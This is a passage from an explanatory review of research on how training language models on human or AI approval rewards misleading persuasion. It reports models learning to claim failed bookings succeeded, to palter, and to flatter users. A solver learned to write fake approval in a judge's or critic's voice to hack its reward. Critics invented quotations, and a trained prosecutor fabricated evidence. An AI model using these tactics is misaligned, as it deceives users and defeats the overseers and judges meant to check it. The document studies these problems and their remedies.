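The comparison with debate is weak because the judges in Khan and colleagues' study could see which quotations a program had verified, and in a debate they also heard from an opponent. The reward models had neither kind of help. They also didn't imitate the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' own study, because those evaluators could consult the passage.

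### What survives

The human results still hold for these particular models, despite the bug in training. People with the passage in front of them accepted many more wrong answers from the trained model. But the reading experiments no longer show what RLHF does when developers give the models the information they need. The one repaired version suggests that a model with that information may learn to answer correctly instead.

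The programming result is less weakened, since the model received most of the problems intact and nobody has shown that fixing the others would remove the effect. However, the reward came from two easy tests rather than human approval. The result shows that a model can learn to satisfy a superficial check and that people who check in the same way will also be fooled.

Together, the two studies support the claim that training on approval favours whatever sounds right when neither the model nor the rater can tell what is true. Developers can avoid this in a reading test by supplying the story, but some questions have no text that would settle them. For example, no trial of Veltorin exists, so the assistant can't learn the right answer by reading more carefully, and a customer who rates its reply on the spot has nothing to check it against. Training could still favour admitting that nobody knows,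 but only if customers rate that answer well.

### Satisfied customers, worse purchases

Liang and colleagues tested this situation in the simulated shop where they measured indifference to truth. In some conversations, the assistant had no information about whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. It claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of these cases before RLHF and 84.5% afterwards. Its internal estimates hadn't deteriorated to match, which suggests that it had stopped reporting them rather than become confused.

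They also looked for *paltering*, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. A fund manager palters by mentioning strong past returns and leaving out the risks. Paltering is closer to sophistry than a false claim is. After RLHF, it rose by 57.8% in the shop and became the most harmful of the four kinds of misleading language they studied. On a scale where the best purchase scores 1 and an unsuitable one scores −1, a paltering reply was associated with a drop of 0.49 before RLHF and 0.89 after.

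These labels are unreliable because human annotators hardly agreed on them. Agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 is no agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The increase in paltering was also much smaller, 7.9%, on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios.

The trained models came from an earlier study, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which a larger language model played the customer and provided the "human" feedback. As training continued, these simulated customers gave higher ratings but made worse purchases. Their average outcome eventually fell below zero, which is worse than buying nothing. When the researchers told the customers what they had actually bought before asking for a rating, satisfaction and outcomes rose together. Only the timing of the ratings and the information behind them had changed, so this is good evidence for the first premise,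 at least for simulated raters.

### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story, and 20 characters played by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winners. Misleading or harmful content increased in nine out of ten comparisons, even though the researchers had instructed the models to stay truthful.

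Some of the increases sound large because the starting rates were low. After training, the share of one model's social media posts that contained disinformation rose 188.6%, from 1.7% to 4.8%. The other model's share fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, and its posts became more popular too.

The sales results are the most relevant to Ruth. Participants who were shown pairs of product descriptions preferred the trained model's version to the original model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. But the share of the trained model's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%, about one extra pitch in 300. That is far too few to explain the preference, so the model must have learned other ways to sell. Some of those could have been sophistical and others fair, and El and Zou's checks for false claims wouldn't distinguish them.

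### Paid annotators and users

"Human approval" can mean the opinion of a paid annotator or of the person who asked the question. A developer can give annotators the relevant documents, enough time and a bonus for being right. The developer can also test them on questions with known answers. Wen and colleagues did this, and dismissed some recruits who agreed with whatever the model argued. Users' ratings cost nothing and come from people who know what they wanted and may later find out whether the advice worked. But users may also want a particular answer, and nobody checks their ratings.

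Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on ratings from people who wrote the prompts themselves produces more sycophantic models than training on ratings from independent raters. A person with a mistaken belief is likely to reveal it in the question and then prefer the reply that shares it. Wen and colleagues used both kinds of rating, since Chatbot Arena's votes come from people judging replies to their own prompts. The false-positive rate rose by about the same amount with each, but this is weak evidence about the conjecture because neither reward model had access to the story.

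Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see this. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling, for instance by raising doubts about the weather. The second tactic is closer to the assistant's treatment of Ruth, because it contains no false statement and the model would have had no reason to mention the weather if the tool had worked. Carroll later worked on the re-examination of Wen and colleagues' study, and he and his co-authors accept there that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead.

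In conversations resembling therapy, the model also learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who would reward it for doing so, while giving sensible advice to the rest. This happened even when only 2% of users were susceptible, so a developer who read a random sample of its conversations could easily miss the problem.

Susceptible users were easy to recognise in the simulation because the researchers had written gullibility or dependence into their descriptions. Such users may also be rarer in practice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. Those users wouldn't necessarily reward manipulation, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the simulation's.

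The clearest case from a real product is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

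OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI made these changes together, it is impossible to tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI's account also covers only the model's agreeableness and doesn't address whether its arguments got worse.

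Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy to weigh against the good ratings, and it released the update.

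## Whether training against a model judge rewards sophistry

Because training can use millions of ratings like Ruth's, developers often have a second language model read and score each reply, which researchers call reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The scoring model is cheap to run and can read every reply in full, but it makes predictable mistakes. Training can reward replies that take advantage of those mistakes, just as it can reward replies that take advantage of Ruth's hopes for Veltorin.

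When researchers trained a model against a fixed judge without an opponent, it learned to persuade the judge to accept wrong answers. Adding an opponent limited this in a Google DeepMind experiment, but the opponents in these studies also learned misleading tactics. Most of those tactics are cruder than the ones that defeated Ruth.

### Debaters trained to win

The 2018 debate proposal was a training method, but most later experiments didn't train the debaters to win. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model to debate copies of itself about stories the judge couldn't read. They trained another copy as a consultant, which argued unopposed. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had trained to imitate human judges.

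Both models became more persuasive. The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the consultant's success rate rose from 36% to about 50%. But the judge's accuracy improved only with the debater, by 4 percentage points.

By the end of training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as at the start. The consultant seemed to quote less, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. Arnesen and colleagues also tested both models with GPT-4o, a judge that neither had trained against. The debaters that did best with the original judge also did best with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51, so the consultant had apparently learned some tricks specific to the original judge.

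The debaters' replies to each other made little difference to the judge's accuracy. The judge did just as well when each side gave only one speech and couldn't answer the other. It was right 77% of the time after full debates and 75% of the time after reading arguments from two consultants who had never seen each other's. Most of the benefit seems to have come from reading a case for both sides.

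Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater a side, so they could measure whether the judge chose correctly but not whether training improved the model's own answers, which a developer training an assistant needs to know.

### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published by Google DeepMind in August 2026, measured it on competition-style mathematics problems. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one comparison run. They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family in three ways:

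- **Solver alone.** The model writes a solution, and a judge decides whether the final answer is correct.
- **Solver and critic.** The same model also plays a critic, which reads the solution and argues against it before the judge decides.
- **True answers.** A program compares the solver's final answer with the correct one, so there is no judge to persuade. This shows roughly how well the solver could do with a perfect reward.

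The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed the same throughout. It could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, so the judge was usually grading a more capable model.

The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward r was the share of votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's reward was 1 − r. If six of the eight votes accepted it, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

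To check whether the judge could still tell right solutions from wrong ones, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of incorrect solutions that it accepts and rejects. MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

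Suppose a solver gets 70 of 100 solutions right both before and after training, but during training it learns to write in a way that makes the judge more lenient.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 63 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 6 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Average reward | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| MCC | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Ratio R | 4.5 | 1.2 |

The reward has risen by a third, but the solver is no better at mathematics. The judge's acceptance used to be good evidence that a solution was right, but it is now very weak evidence.

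Training the solver alone had a similar effect. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined, and the judge's MCC fell. With a critic, MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak. The table gives the highest accuracy on problems kept out of training.

| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Solver alone | 72.6% |
| Solver and critic | 74.7% |
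| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training against the judge and training on true answers. The gain was small, at two percentage points, and the estimate of the gap relies on a single run with true answers. The researchers also acknowledge that their statistics overstate how certain the results are, because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

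The lasting accuracy is more useful than the higher peak, because finding the peak requires an answer key. The researchers had one, so they could see when the solver trained alone had reached its best. A developer without one would see only the rising reward and might keep training until the model was much worse.

When the researchers added the critic, they also cut the learning rate by three quarters and used only half of each batch to train the solver. Slower learning could explain part of the delay in judge hacking, and perhaps part of the higher peak. A solver trained alone at the same reduced rate would have been a fairer comparison.

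### How the solver won over the judge

The solver trained alone relied heavily on mathematical shortcuts, wrote in an authoritative tone and sometimes declared a problem flawed. It also learned to impersonate the judge or the critic in comments approving its own work. It did this in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by the time it was 60% complete.

In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The solver counted 2⁷ = 128 possible piles, because each of letters 1 to 7 might or might not still be there. It then treated letter 9 as always the next one typed, and answered 128. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before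 lunch, or it might arrive after some of the older letters are done. Including those cases gives the correct answer, 704.

The solution contained no justification for this assumption. It listed approving comments attributed to a critic named Bob, ending with "Bob can't find flaws", although this version of training had no critic. It then supplied an explanation for the judge to give and repeated several times that 128 was correct. The judge retraced the steps, made the same assumption and accepted the answer.

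A remark that appears in almost every solution doesn't help the judge distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The researchers didn't test how many wrong answers the judge would have accepted without the impersonation, but they found that these habits were associated with high reward for incorrect answers. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge never changed, so the solver's writing must have caused this.

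Such tricks also carry over to new problems. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, the solver trained on true answers earned much less reward on unfamiliar problems than on familiar ones. The gap was much smaller for the solver trained against the judge. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses vary little between problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

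### What the critic added

When the solver had an opponent, it stopped impersonating the judge, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic learned two main strategies. One was to point out skipped steps or unjustified claims in the solver's work, which often convinced the judge. The other was to nitpick the wording of the problem, for example by asking whether the numbers were meant to be real or complex. This won an occasional vote but rarely a majority.

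At its best, the critic worked as described in the 2018 proposal. In one problem, the solver had to find the minimum value of an expression. It found a lower bound for one quantity, assumed the quantity could reach that bound, and used that assumption to calculate its answer. The critic explained in fewer than 100 words that no valid numbers reach the bound. The judge checked this at length and rejected the solution. In another case, the critic claimed that a correct solution was self-contradictory, and the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the claim.

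The critic's instructions had little lasting influence. In most runs, it was instructed to be an "honest broker" and to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But it received no reward when the judge accepted a solution, so by the end it seldom conceded that one was correct. When it was instructed instead to make the strongest case against the solution, it ended up behaving the same way.

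The researchers also used the true answers to reward a critic whenever the judge correctly accepted or rejected a solution. The critic improved only slowly. In a separate test, the same model readily learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so its difficulty was in convincing the judge of the truth, and this limits what even an honest critic can do.

### Why critiques needed a word limit

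In preliminary experiments for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, critiques had no word limit. They grew longer and longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem. The judge was biased towards long critiques, whatever they contained. The solver's accuracy then collapsed, according to the team's post about the paper.

The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and deducting reward in proportion to any excess. The limits did not apply to the critic's private reasoning. All three limits gave similar accuracy, although at 150 words the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated.

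A word limit does little harm when an error is easy to explain, like the mistake about letter 9, which takes two sentences. But a critic might need several hundred words to show where a 30-step physics argument goes wrong, and a judge who sees only the first 100 could reasonably side with the solver. The researchers accept this drawback, and they think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless something restrains the players.

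The team's post compares the ideal critic to a defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. The post holds that it doesn't matter if the critic lies, because developers will discard everything except the solver's first answer. That is reasonable if learning to lie as the critic doesn't change how the model behaves in other roles. However, the same model plays both critic and solver, so the effects of training it as a critic remain after developers discard the critic's arguments. Nobody yet knows whether a model that has learned to bluff as a critic also bluffs more in other conversations.

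The bluffing became much worse with a weaker judge. The researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and made it answer in fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The critic then regularly invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and put its accusations in capital letters, and it easily swayed the judge.

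Letting the solver reply helped. The solver responded with capitals and accusations of its own, yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. Accuracy came close to what the normal judge achieved with a single critique. The extra reply had made no difference with the normal judge. The number of misleading tactics in a debate is therefore a poor guide to how well the debate trains the solver.

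### When solutions improve and verdicts get worse

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment, which *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses as concurrent work. They used a Qwen3 model as both solver and critic, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as one of the judges. Both the solver's accuracy and judge hacking increased during training.

Their critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive terms, usually without identifying a real error. In the version with four speeches, it also learned to tell the judge at first that the solution appeared correct, then denounce it in the final speech, when the solver could no longer reply. As a result, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

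The solver could improve even while the judge was rejecting good work, because the training method compared several attempts at the same problem and only the differences between their rewards counted. Suppose the judge accepts 12% of right solutions and 4% of wrong ones. It rejects almost everything, but a right solution is still three times as likely to be accepted, so training will favour it. The solver can learn from a harsh judge as long as R stays above 1.

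Both studies found that a critic rewarded only for rejections learns to mislead the judge. They differ mainly in how much the critic misled it. DeepMind's word limit probably explains much of the difference, since its critic also dominated without one. Wells and colleagues allowed speeches of up to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. Their critic also spoke last in the four-speech version, while the solver spoke last in DeepMind's longer debates.

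The DeepMind researchers emphasise the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen3 model could already solve most of the easier problems that Wells and colleagues used. A critic that is rarely given a wrong solution can usually earn reward only by arguing that a correct one is wrong. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has run both setups on the same problems.

Neither study explains why accuracy collapsed in DeepMind's unrestricted runs but rose for Wells and colleagues. The runs that Wells and colleagues published used a single random seed and lasted about 100 steps, so they may have ended before a collapse could begin.

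### Choosing the best of many attempts

Training runs are expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment used a cheaper method to study the same pressures. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker judge scored the results. Picking the highest-scoring solution from a small random sample imitates training, because both favour whatever the judge scores highly.

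If the researchers draw n solutions at random from a pool of N, with replacement, and keep the best, the chance of ending up with the one ranked r from the bottom is

(r ÷ N)ⁿ − ((r − 1) ÷ N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the one the judge rates highest has a 2% chance of being picked in a single draw and an 18% chance in ten draws. The researchers can therefore increase the pressure on the solver or the critic separately by drawing more times, without generating new text.

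On coding problems, selecting solutions by the judge's verdict alone raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the effect on accuracy. On visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI test, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. Letting the solver reply to the critique helped further on the coding problems and puzzles but hurt on formal mathematical proofs.

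Choosing the critique that most lowered the judge's opinion of the solution worked no clearly better than choosing one at random. This raises doubts about whether a critic needs to be trained at all. The DeepMind researchers concluded that it does, because fixed critics did no better than having no critic in their preliminary runs.

Both findings may be right. Selection can choose only from solutions that the model already writes, while training can gradually produce ones that it would almost never have written before, such as a proof with built-in praise from the judge. A fixed critic might cope with selection but fail against training. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't reveal tricks that spread from one question to another. Its main analysis covered 28 questions, and its estimates were too noisy to detect a small benefit from better critiques.

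### Training a prosecutor

The questions in all these experiments had right answers, and the reward was at least meant to favor them. Sometimes, though, a developer just wants a model to persuade. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, studied what such a model learns by having it act as the prosecutor in criminal cases tried at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913.

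The prosecutor was a Qwen3 model with four or eight billion parameters. It received a list of the evidence and made three speeches to a juror played by a larger Qwen model, which reported after each speech how likely it thought the defendant was to be guilty. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was

reward = juror's final belief in guilt − juror's initial belief

The reward didn't depend on whether the defendant was guilty or the speeches were accurate, although the instructions told the prosecutor to be honest.

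After 100 training steps, the prosecutor could raise a sceptical juror's belief by 86 percentage points, compared with 49 for the smaller model and 37 for the larger one before training. It also invented more evidence, with fabricated claims rising from about one per trial to more than six. The models also made up more claims in two settings they hadn't trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

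In one theft case, a constable had found a sailor's missing clothes under a bed. After the prosecutor's first speech, the juror put the chance of guilt at 45%. The prosecutor then claimed that the police had found a handwritten confession, along with surveillance video from a public house. Neither was in the evidence, and surveillance video didn't exist at the time.

The juror had little defence against this. It had been instructed that the prosecutor might withhold evidence but that whatever it revealed was true. The juror couldn't see the evidence list, and no defence lawyer could point out the inventions. Accepting the confession as real was therefore a reasonable inference from a false premise, as with the forged experts in the LoFa benchmark.

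Wei and colleagues had another model check each trial for 42 persuasion strategies, 11 of which they classed as misaligned. The average number of misaligned strategies per trial rose by more than 25%. Fabrication, distortion of real evidence and what they call belief coercion grew the most. Belief coercion means telling the juror what to believe, for example by declaring that the probability of guilt is now over 90%.

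One misaligned category, "procedural manipulation", includes shifting the burden of proof. In a forgery trial, the prosecutor said that a letter from the defendant "should significantly shift the burden of proof in favor of the prosecution". But the category also covers lowering the standard of proof and overriding the juror's stated priorities, so its totals don't measure how often the model shifted the burden.

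The study also lists time pressure, artificial scarcity and playing to a listener's existing beliefs as acceptable strategies, though all three can sell a useless capsule as easily as a good one. It therefore probably undercounts sophistical tactics.

### A remedy for the prosecutor

Wei and colleagues first tried telling the prosecutor model which strategies were forbidden and training it on 614 honest examples. Both helped at the start, but the model soon went back to misaligned strategies when it was rewarded only for the juror's belief. Its private reasoning sometimes showed that it had understood the rules it then broke in its speech.

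They also suspected that the model no longer detected its own fabrications. When they asked it whether fabricated claims from earlier trials were in the evidence, later versions answered yes more often, especially when still playing the prosecutor. Some fabrications were therefore mistakes rather than lies. However, after they trained the model to detect fabrications almost perfectly, it used about as many misaligned strategies as before.

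A penalty worked better. The researchers deducted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy that appeared in a trial. A prosecutor that raised the juror's belief from 10% to 86% would receive a reward of 0.76, but three misaligned strategies would reduce it to -0.14. After 200 steps, the penalty had reduced the number of misaligned strategies.

| Training with the penalty | Smaller model | Larger model |
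|---|---|---|
| No honest examples | −57% | −55% |
| Honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini | −72% | −61% |

The prosecutors became less persuasive than those trained without a penalty, though they still improved on their starting point. The best results came from combining the penalty, the list of rules and the examples from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model.

The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion. This may be partly because the penalty is the same whether a prosecutor invents one piece of evidence or five. Deducting reward for each false claim would remove that loophole.

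The same model imposed the penalties and counted the remaining violations, so part of the improvement could come from prosecutors learning to commit violations that it misses. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts on 30 of the trials, and half of the models that produced those trials had trained with the penalty. This agreement is reassuring, but the reviewers saw the verdicts before giving their own.

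### From learned behaviour to named tactics

The table compares the behaviour in these studies with the concepts from argumentation theory.

| What the model learned to do | Who learned it | Closest concept |
|---|---|---|
| Write approval in the judge's or critic's voice | DeepMind's solver, trained alone | Attributing a commitment to someone who never made it |
| Declare the problem flawed | DeepMind's solver | Evading the burden of proof, if the problem is sound |
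| Nitpick the wording of a problem | DeepMind's critic | A demand for a definition that couldn't change the verdict |
| Invent quotations from the solution | DeepMind's critic, with a weak judge | Straw man, as well as a false statement |
| Condemn a solution without naming an error | Wells and colleagues' critic | Failing to support a claim |
| Approve a solution, then denounce it at the end | Wells and colleagues' critic | An unsupported change of commitment |
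| Repeat the same quotations | Arnesen and colleagues' consultant | Repetition presented as new support |
| Invent evidence | Wei and colleagues' prosecutor | A false premise, not necessarily a fallacy |
| Claim that the burden of proof has moved | Wei and colleagues' prosecutor | Burden shifting |

Impersonating the judge is most like the end of Ruth's first conversation, when the assistant announced that she agreed with it. A commitment store would expose both tactics.

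Wells and colleagues' critic gained its advantage by reversing late, when the solver had no chance to respond. The reversal slightly resembles a motte-and-bailey, because the critic makes a mild claim and then a bold one, but the critic never made the bold claim earlier or retreated from it under challenge.

No training study appears to have measured whether models learn to use the motte-and-bailey, equivocation, persuasive definitions or definitional regress, or to have measured burden shifting separately. DeepMind's unlimited critiques may have included a Gish gallop, but the researchers reported the critiques' length and win rate, not how many separate complaints they contained.

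The experiments gave models little opportunity to use some of these tactics. A solver that writes one solution can't retreat from a claim and return to it later, and mathematics problems contain fewer words whose meaning can be disputed than a promise to restore someone's memory does.

In the Old Bailey trials, the prosecutor speaks three times and the juror states its doubts in between, so a model playing the prosecutor could overstate the evidence, retreat when the juror objects and return to the stronger claim in its closing speech. Wei and colleagues' list of 42 strategies does not include this tactic. Someone could look for it by recording what the prosecutor commits to in transcripts from before and after training.

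## What reduces these tactics in model outputs

Wei and colleagues' penalty and the word limits and opposing critics in DeepMind's experiment all changed how much a model gained by misleading its judge. A developer can also train a model to refuse requests for fallacies, instruct it to argue accurately, fine-tune it on fairer writing, or teach readers to notice bad reasoning.

The accuracy instruction has the strongest evidence. With it, a model became much worse at promoting false conclusions and stayed about as good at arguing against them. But none of the experiments measured whether a remedy reduces motte-and-bailey, burden shifting or definitional regress.

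### Refusing to write a fallacy

Suppose the shop's owner asks a language model to change the subject in reply to Ruth's complaint that no trial supports Veltorin. The model could decline. *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) tested how often models decline by asking four of them to deflect 80 claims with one of three fallacies: a personal attack, an irrelevant topic (a red herring), or a complaint about someone else's wrongdoing (whataboutism). The claims ranged from plain facts, such as "Argentina won the 2022 World Cup", to plain falsehoods, such as "the Earth is flat". Two other models then classified the 23,990 responses.

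| Model | Refused | Wrote the fallacy and named it | Wrote it with no label or caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.3% | 51.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 33.0% | 14.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.1% | 31.4% | 68.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.3% | 19.3% | 79.9% |

The middle column covers responses that label the fallacy, such as "A whataboutism would be:" followed by the whataboutism. A test that counted only refusals would class these as ordinary compliance, although the label warns anyone who reads the whole response. The label doesn't protect Ruth, because the shop's owner can delete it before sending her the rest. Kanke suggests that developers could search for such labels to monitor how often their models write fallacies, but leaves open whether labelled fallacies do less harm.

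Models refused about as often when the claim was true (27.1% on average) as when it was false (25.5%), but rewording the request could change a single model's refusal rate by nearly 100 percentage points. The models therefore seem to react to the wording of a request rather than to whether the reply would mislead anyone. In eight responses, however, Claude declined to deflect a claim because it was true.

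People haven't checked the two models' classifications, though the models agreed 98.9% of the time on whether a response was a refusal. A larger problem is that a model can refuse only what someone requests. Every request in DeflectBench asked for a deflection, and most named the fallacy. Nobody asked Ruth's assistant for a deflection, but the shop asked it to sell capsules, and it could have learned the tactics from training on customers' ratings.

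### Telling a model to be accurate

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to a model that argued for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so when the model argued against a theory, its position was nearly always correct.

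The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. In the third, the instructions told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% |
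| Standard, told to be accurate | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% |

Dividing the fall by the rise gives 0.9 in the first row, 1.1 in the second and 2.4 in the third. This is close to the ratio R, but it compares how far people's beliefs moved rather than how many people the model won over. Without the instruction, arguing for the truth gave the model no detectable advantage on average. Participants who talked to the version without safeguards rated its arguments for the theories as stronger than its arguments against them (4.11 out of 5 compared with 3.84).

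The instruction worked in two ways. In 14.8% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often started to lay out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the others, the model argued for the theory but had only 64% of the standard version's effect. By a rough calculation, weaker arguments account for about four of the seven points that the instruction removed, and the conversations where the model didn't promote the theory account for the other three.

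Some models behave this way without the instruction. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four newer models explicit permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when they argued for a theory. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most conversations where it was told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists such requests.

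An accuracy instruction would have helped Ruth considerably, because it should have kept the assistant from claiming, without grounds, that Veltorin restores memory. Its other replies defended that claim. But the instruction only works if the model's training gave it accurate information on the subject. GPT-4o's training data contained a great deal about the moon landings and would have contained much less about an obscure capsule. Somebody also has to write the instruction, and a shop that profits from the false claim has little reason to.

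### Misleading with accurate statements

When told to be accurate, GPT-4o still raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points. The standard version's most accurate quarter of conversations raised belief by 11.5 points and was hardly less misleading than the rest. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, in which a model emphasises suggestive facts or leaves out their context without saying anything false. They distinguish the *local* truth of each statement from the *global* truth of the conclusion.

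A hypothetical case shows how much the two can differ. Suppose researchers have run 20 small trials of Veltorin. Each trial has an 80% chance of a positive result if Veltorin works, and a 5% chance of a positive result by luck if it doesn't. The assistant accurately tells Ruth that a placebo-controlled trial found an improvement in memory.

If the assistant picked that trial at random, the result is 16 times as likely if Veltorin works (0.80 ÷ 0.05), and Ruth's initial 30% should rise to 87%. But suppose the assistant looked through all 20 trials and would have mentioned only a success. The chance of at least one success in 20 trials is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, if the capsule is useless, and practically 100% if it works. A reported success is then only 1.6 times as likely if Veltorin works, and Ruth's estimate should rise only to 40%.

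The sentence is the same in both cases, and a fact-checker would approve it in both. It is sophistical because of how the assistant chose it. Ruth can't see that choice, but she can ask how many other trials there were and what they found.

Corrections may also work less well against a misleading selection of facts than against lies. At the end of the experiments, a second conversation rebutted the false claims that participants had heard, and in the first experiment this left their belief 5.8 points below where it had started. A misleading selection of facts contains no false claim to rebut, so the correction would have to supply what the first speaker left out.

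### What developers' rules require

OpenAI's published rules for its models cover more than accuracy. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025) required that the assistant never "steer the user in pursuit of an agenda of its own", and listed psychological manipulation, concealment of relevant facts and selective emphasis as possible forms of steering. On questions with several sides, the assistant had to give the strongest arguments for each side and allocate attention according to how widely each was accepted and how much evidence supported it. The rules also classed withholding information as lying if that information would materially change the user's understanding.

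They still allowed one-sided argument on request. If a user writes that taxes are bad and asks the assistant to change their mind, the assistant should argue for taxes. This seems right because the user asked for a one-sided argument and knows they are getting one.

Ruth asked for evidence, and the assistant argued for the capsules without telling her it was doing so. Under the rule on withholding information, it should have told her that it had no trial to show her, but none of its replies did. The honesty rule was a default, however, and a developer could override it with an explicit instruction. Simply telling the assistant to sell capsules wouldn't have overridden it, but telling it to conceal the missing evidence might have. OpenAI warned that deceiving people in this way could still break its separate usage policies.

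OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report an August 2026 update to the rules that clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. At the end of Ruth's second conversation, the advice to cancel her appointment rested on such a premise.

A published rule doesn't guarantee the behaviour. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes the rules as partly a target and not a claim that its models already follow them perfectly. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 older models against their developers' rules, with other models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored an average of 84% on Anthropic's rules, which Anthropic calls Claude's constitution. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's, but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. (A simplified list of OpenAI's September 2025 rules, in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*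 (2026), includes a ban on helping with the targeted manipulation of political views.)

### Fine-tuning with a detector's help

In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) also tried an instruction first. They told GPT-4o to be factual and not to produce propaganda, then asked it for propaganda. Their detector classed 99% of the resulting articles as propaganda, the same share as without the instruction. Here the user's request contradicted the instruction. Costello and colleagues had more success, perhaps because their accuracy instruction came with the request to persuade, and GPT-4o could follow both.

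Jose and colleagues therefore tried to change the model itself. They used one detector to decide whether a whole article was propaganda and six others to find these techniques in single sentences:

- name-calling
- loaded language, meaning words chosen for their emotional force
- casting doubt on someone's credibility
- appeals to fear
- flag-waving, which plays on loyalty to a nation or group
- exaggeration or minimisation

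The six detectors had an average F1 of 0.82. The researchers left "doubt" out of their later counts because its detector agreed poorly with human annotators.

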